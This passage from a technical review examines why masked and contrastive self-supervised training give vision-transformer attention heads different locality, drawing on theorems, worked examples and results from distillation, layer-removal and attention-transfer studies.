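Let $\mathrm{Attn}_{p \to \mathcal{P}_{k,j}}$ be the total attention that patch $p$ gives to the visible patches of area $\mathcal{P}_{k,j}$. Theorem 4.1 covers gaps from −0.5 to 1, except values near zero. After enough steps of gradient descent, the loss at each patch is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum, and for every hidden patch $p$ in area $j$

$$\left(1 - \mathrm{Attn}_{p \to \mathcal{P}_{k,j}}\right)^2 \le O(\epsilon)$$

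Each hidden patch thus gives almost all its attention to visible patches in its own area, whether that area is large or small.

The proof tracks how the correlations change during training. At the start, the head attends to each area in proportion to its number of visible patches. Let $a_1$ be the attention that a hidden patch gives to the large area and $a_n$ the attention it gives to its own, smaller area. The patch's correlation with its own feature rises at a rate of roughly $a_n(1-a_n)^2$, while its correlation with the large area's feature falls at roughly $a_1[a_1(1-a_1)+a_n(1-a_n)]$.

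Early in training, these rates are on the order of $a_n$ and $a_1^2$, and the sign of $\Delta$ determines which is larger. If $\Delta$ is positive, training first reduces the patch's attention to the large area. Once the patch's correlation with the large area's feature has fallen to about $-\frac{\Delta}{2L}\log P$, the rise in its correlation with its own feature becomes the dominant change. If $\Delta$ is negative, the patch learns its own feature from the start. Patches in the large area do so for any $\Delta$.

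As the correlation grows, attention to the right area increases, which makes the correlation grow faster until little error is left to correct. The position-position correlations stay near zero throughout because the update for a pair of positions uses only one visible patch in an area, while the update for a feature combines evidence from all of them.

### Theorem 4.4: contrastive training

The contrastive theorem adds random noise to the patches and a penalty on large entries of $Q$. It covers the same range of gaps, but the result is very different. After enough steps, the loss is close to its minimum, and with high probability every patch $p$ in every area satisfies

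$$1 - \mathrm{Attn}_{p \to \mathcal{P}_{k,1}} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{poly}(P)}$$

where $\mathcal{P}_{k,1}$ is the large area and $\mathrm{poly}(P)$ is a quantity that grows as a power of $P$. All patches attend almost entirely to the large area. Their correlation with its feature grows to the order of $\log P$, while their other feature correlations shrink towards zero as $P$ grows.

In this proof, the large area's correlation rises at a rate proportional to the product of the attention it receives in the two copies. The rate for a small area contains smaller products, so its correlation rises more slowly. Because attention starts out uniform, the large area has this advantage from the first step, and each increase in its attention widens the advantage.

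The last part of the proof compares the trained model with an ideal one that has learned only the large areas' features. Those features are enough to distinguish the clusters, so the ideal model's loss is already close to the minimum. The objective therefore doesn't lead the head to learn the small areas' features as well.

### Ten patches

For example, an image might have eight patches of sky and two of a kite, with both features at strength 1. Masking hides half of the image, leaving four sky patches and one kite patch visible. The head starts with a weight of 0.1 on each of the ten patches, so it gives a total of 0.4 to visible sky, 0.1 to visible kite and 0.5 to hidden patches, which contain nothing.

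In masked training, the head must reconstruct the hidden kite patch as $v_{\text{kite}}$, but it predicts $0.4\,v_{\text{sky}} + 0.1\,v_{\text{kite}}$. The exact gradient of the loss lowers the hidden patch's correlation with sky at a rate of 0.132 and raises its correlation with kite at a rate of 0.097, so at first the patch mainly learns to stop attending to the sky. If the correlations later reach −3 for sky and 5 for kite, the hidden patch gives 97% of its attention to the visible kite patch.

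Suppose that in contrastive training both copies have the same numbers of visible patches and the negatives come from other clusters. The similarity between the copies starts at $0.4^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.17$, of which sky contributes 0.16. If all patches change their attention together, raising the sky correlation increases the similarity at a rate of 0.092. Raising the kite correlation reduces the similarity at a rate of 0.007, because it takes attention away from the sky.

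The next table compares four attention patterns. The third column gives the plain dot-product similarity used in the theory. The last column gives the similarity after scaling each image vector to length one, as is common in contrastive learning.

| Attention pattern | Image vector | Dot product of the two copies | After scaling to length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, as at the start | $0.4\,v_{\text{sky}} + 0.1\,v_{\text{kite}}$ | 0.17 | 1 |
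| All patches attend to visible sky | $v_{\text{sky}}$ | 1 | 1 |
| All patches attend to the visible kite | $v_{\text{kite}}$ | 1 | 1 |
| Each patch attends to its own area | $0.8\,v_{\text{sky}} + 0.2\,v_{\text{kite}}$ | 0.68 | 1 |

Attending only to the kite would satisfy the objective equally well as attending only to the sky. The head learns to attend to the sky because it starts with more sky patches. The dot product is higher when all patches attend to the same area than when each attends to its own, but this advantage disappears once the vectors are normalized to length one. Theorem 4.4 may therefore not apply to contrastive methods that normalize their vectors.

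### How far the theory applies to real models

The theory leaves out the multiple layers and heads, learned values, and residual connections of a real ViT. It assumes that features are perfectly separate and that patches within an area are identical, and its results describe what happens as the number of patches grows very large. It also uses different attention formulas for the two objectives. In the contrastive formula, a patch's own content has no effect on where it attends, so its attention can't depend on how similar other patches are to it.

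The theory and the experiments disagree most seriously about position. Under Theorem 4.2, position-position correlations stay near zero during masked training. But Yue and colleagues found that attention in the first layer of MAE's decoder depended mostly on position, and Walmer and colleagues found offset heads deep in the encoder.

The theory can explain why masked training makes attention depend on the query, but it doesn't predict short attention distances, probably because it uses artificial images. In these images, the areas change from cluster to cluster and neighbouring patches have no special relation. In photographs, neighbouring patches tend to look alike whatever the subject, so attending by position works across many images.

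Huang and colleagues also tested ViT-B/16 models trained with MAE, MoCo v3, DINO and DeiT. For each query patch, they listed the coordinates of the ten patches with the highest attention weights, from highest to lowest. They then averaged the distance between these lists over all pairs of queries. A low score means that the queries attend to similar places. In the last layer, across 152 images, MAE had more diverse attention than the other three models.

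This agrees with Park and colleagues' measurements but is weak evidence for the theory. The contrastive theorem assumes that every patch's output enters the loss, but in the last layer of MoCo v3, DINO and DeiT, only the class token's output does. The test therefore covers the one layer where indirect training through shared weights could produce the same result. DeiT's low diversity also needs a separate explanation because the theorems don't cover supervised training. Changing the relative sizes of the areas in the training images would test the proposed mechanism more directly.

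### Contrast between patches

If attention converges because the objective uses a single vector per image, comparing individual patches across views should have a different effect. *Patch-Level Contrasting without Patch Correspondence for Accurate and Dense Contrastive Representation Learning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduces such a method, ADCLR. It uses no negative examples, so it is closer to DINO than to MoCo v3.

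ADCLR cuts ten small query crops from an image, shrinks each to the size of one patch, and adds them as extra tokens to both views of that image. The loss compares each crop's output in view A with the same crop's output in view B:

$$\mathcal{L} = H\!\left(h_A^{\mathrm{cls}}, h_B^{\mathrm{cls}}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q} H\!\left(h_A^{(i)}, h_B^{(i)}\right)$$

The first term is DINO's loss on the class token. In the second, $Q$ is the number of crops, $h^{(i)}$ is the output for crop $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the patch-level part. The crops attend to the ordinary patches, but those patches and the class token don't attend to the crops.

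Zhang and colleagues justify this one-way attention with a theorem. If attention runs in both directions and the crops far outnumber the $N$ ordinary patches, almost all the tokens in the two views are identical. A crop's output is then nearly the same weighted sum in both views, so the loss is close to zero even though the network has learned nothing about the image. They call this collapse, but it is unrelated to homogeneous attention.

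Zhang and colleagues' proof covers one layer with one head and uses squared error instead of ADCLR's actual loss. In practice, two-way attention did lower accuracy to about 50% with 196 crops, compared with 68.8% for one-way attention. But it also lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points with a single crop, which the theorem doesn't explain because one crop can't outnumber the patches. They suggest that accuracy falls because the crops are present in pretraining and absent afterwards.

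The ADCLR paper doesn't report attention distances, so it doesn't directly show whether patch-level contrast produces local heads. Compared with DINO, ADCLR raised a ViT-S model's linear-probing accuracy on ImageNet only from 77.0% to 77.5%, but raised its object-detection score from 40.8 to 44.3. The larger gain on detection, which requires locating objects, suggests that the patch tokens kept more local information, but this is indirect evidence about the heads.

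ADCLR's heads may also differ from those of masked models. Unlike a mask token, a query crop has content but no position embedding, and it may come from a part of the image that neither view includes. The model can match the crop to related patches only by their appearance, wherever they are. Contrastive training on patches could therefore make attention depend on the query without making it local.

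## Changing head locality on purpose, and what it does to performance

Masked models tend to do better after fine-tuning, while models that compare views do better under linear probing. Their late heads also differ, but the heads may not cause the difference in accuracy, because the pretraining objective also changes the features. A better test is to change the heads of one model and measure its accuracy. Several teams have run similar experiments, but none changed only attention distance. The closest restricted MoCo's attention to a window.

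### Restricting MoCo's attention to a window

Park and colleagues predicted that making MoCo's attention local would help fine-tuning and hurt linear probing. They masked attention so that each patch could attend only to patches in a window around it. As the window shrank, linear-probing accuracy fell and fine-tuning accuracy rose, which made MoCo's results more like SimMIM's. They plot the trend without listing the accuracies.

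This is fairly good evidence that restricting attention matters, because the objective stayed the same. The opposite trends also rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that a smaller window makes the model better or worse overall.

It is weaker evidence about distance specifically, since a window also forces attention to depend on the query. On a 14 by 14 grid with windows of 7 by 7 patches, patches in opposite corners share no keys, so they can't have the same attention map. If every patch attended evenly within its window, the normalised mutual information (NMI) would be about 0.32, compared with zero for uniform attention over the whole image. The mean attention distance would fall from 116.5 to about 42 pixels. Either change could have caused the better fine-tuning.

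A useful control would let each query attend only to its own fixed set of 49 patches scattered over the image, so that attention depends on the query without being local. If fine-tuning accuracy rose as much as it does with windows, short attention distances would not explain the gain.

It also matters how the window applied to MoCo v3's class token and whether it stayed in place during fine-tuning, but Park and colleagues don't report either. The class token has no position and therefore no natural window. If it could still exchange information with every patch, information could pass between distant patches through it.

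In ViT-P's supervised experiments, starting heads with restricted windows raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 but not on ImageNet. Restricting attention may therefore help mainly when the training signal doesn't already lead the model to a good solution.

Xie and colleagues ran a related comparison on RepLKNet, a convolutional network with very large kernels. It normally needs small extra kernels during training, which make it more local. With SimMIM pretraining and no extra kernels, it reached 83.3% on ImageNet, close to the 83.5% of a supervised version with them. SimMIM also shortened the distances covered by the large kernels. But Xie and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a supervised network without the small kernels, so the comparison doesn't show how much each source of locality contributed.

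### Training a new student on a contrastive model's features

In *Contrastive Learning Rivals Masked Image Modeling in Fine-tuning via Feature Distillation*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2022) changed head locality without restricting attention to a window. They trained a randomly initialized student to reproduce the output features of a frozen pretrained teacher, then fine-tuned the student instead of the teacher.

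Teacher and student receive the same augmented view of an image. The teacher's features are normalised to a common scale, which Wei and colleagues call whitening, and a linear map $g$ converts the student's features to the teacher's dimensions. If $s$ and $t$ are corresponding features and $r = g(s) - \mathrm{whiten}(t)$ is the error, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(s,t) = \begin{cases} r^2/(2\beta) & \text{if } |r| \le \beta \\ |r| - \beta/2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

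with $\beta = 2$. This penalises small errors by their square and large ones by their absolute size. Training for the main results lasted 300 epochs on ImageNet-1k. The student also used a relative position term, shared by all layers, and randomly skipped parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting.

Before distillation, the heads in the deeper layers of DINO, DeiT and CLIP had nearly the same attention distances. The students' heads had a wider range of attention distances and less similar attention maps. The maps also had more of the diagonal patterns that appear when patches attend to others at fixed displacements. The heads therefore became more diverse, but not necessarily all more local.

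The table gives each model's results before and after distillation. ADE20K is a semantic segmentation benchmark, scored by the average overlap between predicted and labelled regions. EsViT is another self-supervised method that compares views.

| Model | ImageNet fine-tuning | ImageNet linear probing | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ViT-B | 82.8 → 83.8 | 78.2 → 76.1 | 46.2 → 47.7 |
| EsViT, Swin-B | 83.9 → 85.1 | 81.3 → 80.4 | 47.3 → 48.9 |
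| CLIP, ViT-B | 82.9 → 84.9 | 79.5 → 80.3 | 49.5 → 52.8 |
| CLIP, ViT-L | 86.1 → 87.7 | 83.5 → 84.8 | 53.5 → 55.7 |
| DeiT, ViT-B | 81.8 → 83.0 | Not reported | 47.0 → 48.0 |
| MAE, ViT-B | 83.6 → 83.8 | Not reported | Not reported |

DINO and EsViT show the same trade-off as MoCo with windows, with better fine-tuning but worse linear probing. CLIP improved on both tests, so more diverse heads don't always worsen linear probing. MAE already had diverse heads and gained only 0.2 points. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefits of distillation and masked modelling partly overlap.

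MAE's small gain also makes it unlikely that extra training alone explains the other improvements, but it doesn't rule out causes unrelated to the heads. For example, the loss surface around most of the models became flatter, which could make fine-tuning easier whether or not the heads were responsible.

The relative position term might explain the improvement, since it gives a student an easy way to form local heads. To test this, Wei and colleagues trained students for 100 epochs with absolute positions instead. Fine-tuning accuracy still rose by 1.1 points for CLIP (1.4 with the shared relative term), 0.6 for DINO (0.8) and 0.5 for DeiT (0.9). Most of the improvement therefore comes from the rest of the method. The diagonal patterns also appeared without the relative term.

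Their comparison of distillation targets is more informative about why the heads change. Again, each student trained for 100 epochs.

| Target for the student | CLIP | DINO | DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 82.9 | 82.8 | 81.8 |
| Class token | 81.7 | 82.2 | 78.0 |
| Average of the patch features | 83.4 | 82.8 | 82.0 |
| Full feature map | 84.3 | 83.6 | 82.7 |

Training the student to match a target for every patch worked best, while matching only the class token made all three models worse than their teachers. This fits the explanation that an image-level loss produces similar, global heads and a patch-level loss keeps them diverse. The student sees the whole image, so masking isn't necessary. But the full feature map contains much more information than one vector, which could also explain the difference, and Wei and colleagues report head distances only for students trained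 on the full map. Measuring head distances in the class-token students would show whether they change together with accuracy.

One result suggests that diverse heads might not be enough to improve fine-tuning. Without whitening, which normalises the target, the DeiT student reached 81.7%, slightly below its teacher. With whitening, it reached 82.7% and surpassed the teacher. This inference assumes that the student without whitening also had diverse heads.

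### Combining the SimMIM and MoCo losses

Park and colleagues also trained one network on both objectives at once, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MIM}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MIM}}$ is SimMIM's loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}$ is MoCo's. A value of $\lambda = 0$ gives SimMIM and $\lambda = 1$ gives MoCo. They analysed the heads at $\lambda = 0.2$. This doesn't mean that MoCo supplied a fifth of the training signal, because the two losses have different scales.

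In this hybrid, attention depended on the query in the early layers but not at the end of the network. The early layers also strengthened fine spatial detail, while the last layers reduced it. The combined model thus resembled SimMIM early on and MoCo later. On ImageNet, hybrids outperformed both parent methods under linear probing and after fine-tuning. The model with $\lambda = 0.2$ was also the best on two other tasks:

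| Model | iNaturalist 2018 accuracy | ADE20K segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| SimMIM | 62.1 | 35.4 |
| Hybrid, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 68.8 | 42.2 |
| MoCo | 66.2 | 39.7 |

The new loss produced local early heads and global late heads, but it could also have improved the features in other ways, so these scores don't show that this arrangement is best.

The segmentation scores count against Park and colleagues' argument elsewhere that homogeneous attention makes contrastive models unsuitable for tasks that need a prediction at every location. Segmentation is such a task, and MoCo beat SimMIM on it by 4.3 points. The hybrid scored higher still, although its late heads had also largely stopped depending on the query.

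Park and colleagues pretrained for only 100 epochs, which may have been too short for SimMIM. Wei and colleagues list an ADE20K score of 47.6 for a SimMIM ViT-B, compared with 46.2 for DINO, though the segmentation set-ups may differ between the two papers. It is therefore unclear which of the two parent methods segments better, but the hybrid's result still shows that late heads can be nearly homogeneous in a model that segments images better than both parents.

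Park and colleagues suggest applying a masked loss to the early layers and a contrastive loss to the later ones. That would give researchers more control over where each type of head develops. Comparing this model with one with the losses swapped would test the arrangement better than changing $\lambda$.

### Removing late layers

If the last layers are wasted on similar global heads, a model might do better without those layers. Xie and colleagues tested this on SwinV2-B, a later version of Swin with 24 layers, 18 of them in the third of its four stages. They removed layers from the end of supervised and SimMIM models, then fine-tuned what remained to locate body joints in COCO photographs and to estimate depth in indoor scenes from NYUv2.

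Removing two to eight layers improved the supervised model's pose result and left its depth result about the same, but the SimMIM model did not benefit. The two models performed almost equally when they kept only the first nine layers of the third stage and the stages before it, as the next table shows. The table's scores for complete models come from the study's main comparison. Higher is better for pose, and lower is better for depth.

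| Model | Pose, shortened | Pose, complete | Depth error, shortened | Depth error, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 75.8 | 75.2 | 0.376 | 0.352 |
| SimMIM | 75.5 | 77.6 | 0.382 | 0.304 |

SimMIM's advantage on these tasks therefore depends on its later layers. The supervised model gains little from its own later layers and does slightly better on pose without them. Xie and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity among the heads in the supervised model's last layers.

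However, removing a layer removes much more than its attention pattern. The last supervised layers also specialise in ImageNet's classes, which are of little use for locating an elbow. Dropping layers from MoCo v3 would help separate the effect of similar heads from the effect of class specialisation, because its late heads are also alike but it was trained without labels.

The network's architecture could also matter. Swin's third stage has a grid twice as fine in each direction as its fourth, so a model that stops in the third stage gives the pose predictor more precise locations. This can't explain the whole result, because the SimMIM model has the same architecture and got worse.

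Park and colleagues also tested layers by resetting some of them in a pretrained model to random weights, which keeps the model the same size, and then fine-tuning the whole model on ImageNet. Resetting a few early layers hurt SimMIM much more than MoCo, while resetting late layers hurt SimMIM only a little. They ran the experiment once, with the same fine-tuning settings for both models.

SimMIM's heads differ most from MoCo's in the late layers. If SimMIM still classifies ImageNet images well without those layers, its late local heads are unlikely to be the main reason for its high fine-tuning accuracy. They could still be important for pose or depth estimation, which need more precise spatial information.

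The amount of labelled data may also matter. In *An Experimental Study on Exploring Strong Lightweight Vision Transformers*, the lower layers of pretrained ViT-Tiny models mattered more when fine-tuning data was plentiful, and the higher layers when it was scarce. Masked pretraining generally beat contrastive pretraining on ImageNet but did much worse on small datasets. The researchers added distillation from a larger MAE model to correct this weakness, and the best resulting ViT-Tiny reached 79.4% on ImageNet.

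### How fine-tuning changes the heads

Fine-tuning replaces a patch-level objective with an image-level one in the same network. If the patch-level objective is what makes heads in late layers local, those heads should become more global during fine-tuning. In SimMIM's ViT-B, they do at least become less dependent on the query.

Xie and colleagues found a similar change in SwinV2-B. After fine-tuning on ImageNet labels, a SimMIM model's attention distances and entropies looked much like those of a supervised model trained from scratch, although the heads in its last two layers were still more diverse.

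The usual fine-tuning recipe may affect where these changes happen, because it gives later layers a higher learning rate. With the decay factor of 0.65 that Park and colleagues used on a 12-layer ViT-B, the first layer's rate is less than 1% of the last layer's, so early heads can change less than late ones, regardless of the new objective.

This complicates any claim that local heads in late layers are good for fine-tuning, since fine-tuning changes the heads that pretraining produced. Local heads might be a better starting point even if the finished model needs more global attention. The ViT-Tiny study proposes a version of this idea, in which masked pretraining leaves some layers more local after fine-tuning and thereby improves ImageNet accuracy. The attention maps make this plausible, but the fine-tuned models also inherit everything else from pretraining, which could explain the improvement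 instead.

### Transferring only the attention maps

In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) separated the attention maps from everything else a model learns in pretraining. Both of their methods train a randomly initialised student to classify images.

In attention copy, a frozen teacher processes each image and supplies all the attention maps. The student uses these maps but learns its own values and all its other weights. In attention distillation, the student computes its own maps, and an extra loss pulls them towards the teacher's:

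$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} = \mathcal{H}\big[\mathrm{softmax}(Q_sK_s^\top),\ \mathrm{softmax}(Q_tK_t^\top)\big]$$

Here $Q$ and $K$ are the queries and keys of the student ($s$) and teacher ($t$), and $\mathcal{H}$ is the cross-entropy. The total is the sum of this term over all heads and layers. After training, the student runs without the teacher.

With an MAE teacher, a ViT-L student reached 85.1% on ImageNet by copying the teacher's attention maps and 85.7% by distilling them. Training from scratch gave 83.0%, and fine-tuning all of MAE's weights gave 85.7%, so the attention maps alone can account for the whole benefit of MAE pretraining in this setting. The students' features were no more similar to the fine-tuned model's than a from-scratch network's were, so the students hadn't simply relearned the same features.

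Copying attention maps from the pretrained MAE gave 85.1%, while copying them from a fine-tuned MAE gave 85.6%, so adapting attention to classification adds about half a point. The pretrained maps were enough for most of the gain, even though MAE had learned them by reconstructing pixels.

If local attention were the reason, MAE should be a better teacher than models whose late heads attend globally. Li and colleagues' results only partly support this prediction. FLIP in the table is a version of CLIP trained on partly masked images.

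| Teacher | Model size | From scratch | Attention copy | Attention distillation | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ViT-L | 83.0 | 85.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| MoCo v3 | ViT-L | 83.0 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| FLIP | ViT-L | 83.0 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 87.4 |
| Random weights | ViT-L | 83.0 | 72.7 | 76.3 | 83.0 |
| MAE | ViT-B | 82.5 | 82.0 | 83.4 | 83.6 |
| DINO | ViT-B | 82.5 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 83.2 |

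MAE is clearly better than MoCo v3 as a teacher for ViT-L. With ViT-B, copying DINO's maps worked slightly better than copying MAE's, while distillation favoured MAE. FLIP was the best teacher overall. Its objective, like CLIP's, depends on one vector per image, so its late heads may well be global, but Li and colleagues don't report their attention distances. FLIP was also trained on about two billion captioned images, which could have produced better maps for reasons unrelated to locality.

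Copying from MoCo v3 or DINO gave lower accuracy than training from scratch, as did copying from MAE with ViT-B. The paper's claim that copying achieves most of the benefit for every pretraining method is therefore too strong.

Untrained heads spread their weight almost evenly, so the random teacher tests the effect of nearly uniform attention. A student that copied this teacher's attention maps scored more than 10 points lower than one that learned its own. Attention that is global only because it is nearly uniform evidently hurts a classifier badly, but the result is only weak evidence about trained global heads that follow objects.

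MAE's attention maps probably provide more than a fixed local pattern, since such a pattern should work about as well when the teacher is pretrained on different photographs. When Li and colleagues pretrained the teacher on COCO instead of ImageNet, accuracy from copying its maps fell from 85.1% to 83.1%, while accuracy from full fine-tuning fell only from 85.7% to 85.2%. COCO is much smaller than ImageNet, so the fall may partly reflect weaker training. An MAE teacher pretrained on ImageNet helped a student on iNaturalist 2018, but distillation reached only 74.1%, compared with 79.9% for fine-tuning.

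Attention maps also recovered only part of the benefit for object detection. On COCO, a ViT-B scored 39.1 when trained from scratch, 43.6 with distillation, and 46.3 with fine-tuning. Pretrained features seem to matter more for detection than for ImageNet classification.

### Which maps matter, and why some teachers fail

Copying attention maps from more of MAE's layers always helped, though accuracy roughly levelled off once the student received the last 15 of 24. Maps from the last layers were more useful than those from the first, which seems to contradict Park and colleagues' finding that SimMIM can lose its late layers with little harm.

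One possible reason is that SimMIM's last layers partly act as a decoder, while MAE has a separate one. The experiments also differ in what they transfer. Resetting a late layer discards its weights but lets the network learn new attention there, with help from pretrained early layers. In Li and colleagues' experiment, no layer starts with pretrained features. Repeating both tests on the same MAE model would show which difference matters.

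Li and colleagues also copied only some of the heads in each layer, and the benefit had almost levelled off at 12 of 16 heads. They chose the heads by their order in the network, but choosing them by attention distance would be more revealing. If copying MAE's most local heads helped more than copying the same number of global ones, that would be much stronger evidence that locality helps than a comparison of different teachers provides.

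Later work found that attention transfer helps with only some teachers. In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 teachers from 11 model families, training each student for 20 epochs. Teachers from seven families helped: DeiT, DINO, MoCo v3, MAE, iBOT, SigLIP 2 and SAM, a segmentation model. Students of the other four, DINOv2, DINOv2 with registers, CLIP and BEiTv2, did worse than students trained from scratch, by up to 5.1 points.

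Neither locality nor the type of objective predicts this split. MAE's local heads transferred successfully, but so did the global late heads of DINO, MoCo v3 and DeiT. Transfer also had mixed results within each broad type of self-supervised objective. It worked for DINO but not DINOv2, for SigLIP 2 but not CLIP, and for MAE but not BEiTv2.

Qin and colleagues attribute the failures to differences in architecture. DINOv2, for example, multiplies each layer's updates by learned scales, which the standard student lacks. Students of the failing teachers could match their teachers' attention in early layers but not in the last three. Adding the missing components to the students, with random initial weights, let them match it in every layer and turned the losses into gains.

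By themselves, these components lowered the accuracy of students trained from scratch by 2.3 to 3.0 points. The gains are relative to these lower baselines, so a student with a small gain could still be less accurate than a standard one trained from scratch.

Qin and colleagues describe copying as freezing the teacher's attention weights inside the student, but they also say that the student then has the teacher's maps by construction. Both can't be true if the student's features differ from the teacher's, because the same weights would produce different maps from different features. Because the method is unclear, their copying results may not be directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues, whose teacher computes the maps itself.

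In a test of how well each teacher's last-layer attention locates objects, DINO scored 79.9%, DINOv2 69.8%, CLIP 68.9% and DeiT 51.6%. DeiT was a successful teacher despite having the lowest score, so attention maps don't need to follow objects closely for transfer to work.

Finally, attention isn't always the most useful part of a pretrained model. When Qin and colleagues initialised only the attention weights from DeiT-S and fine-tuned everything, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 71.7%. Initialising only the small token-wise networks, which process each token separately and so have no attention distance, raised it to 77.7%. For CLIP, the attention weights alone lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 69.4%, while the token-wise networks raised it to 74.7%. The test did not include MAE, the pretraining method whose benefit is most plausibly explained by attention maps.
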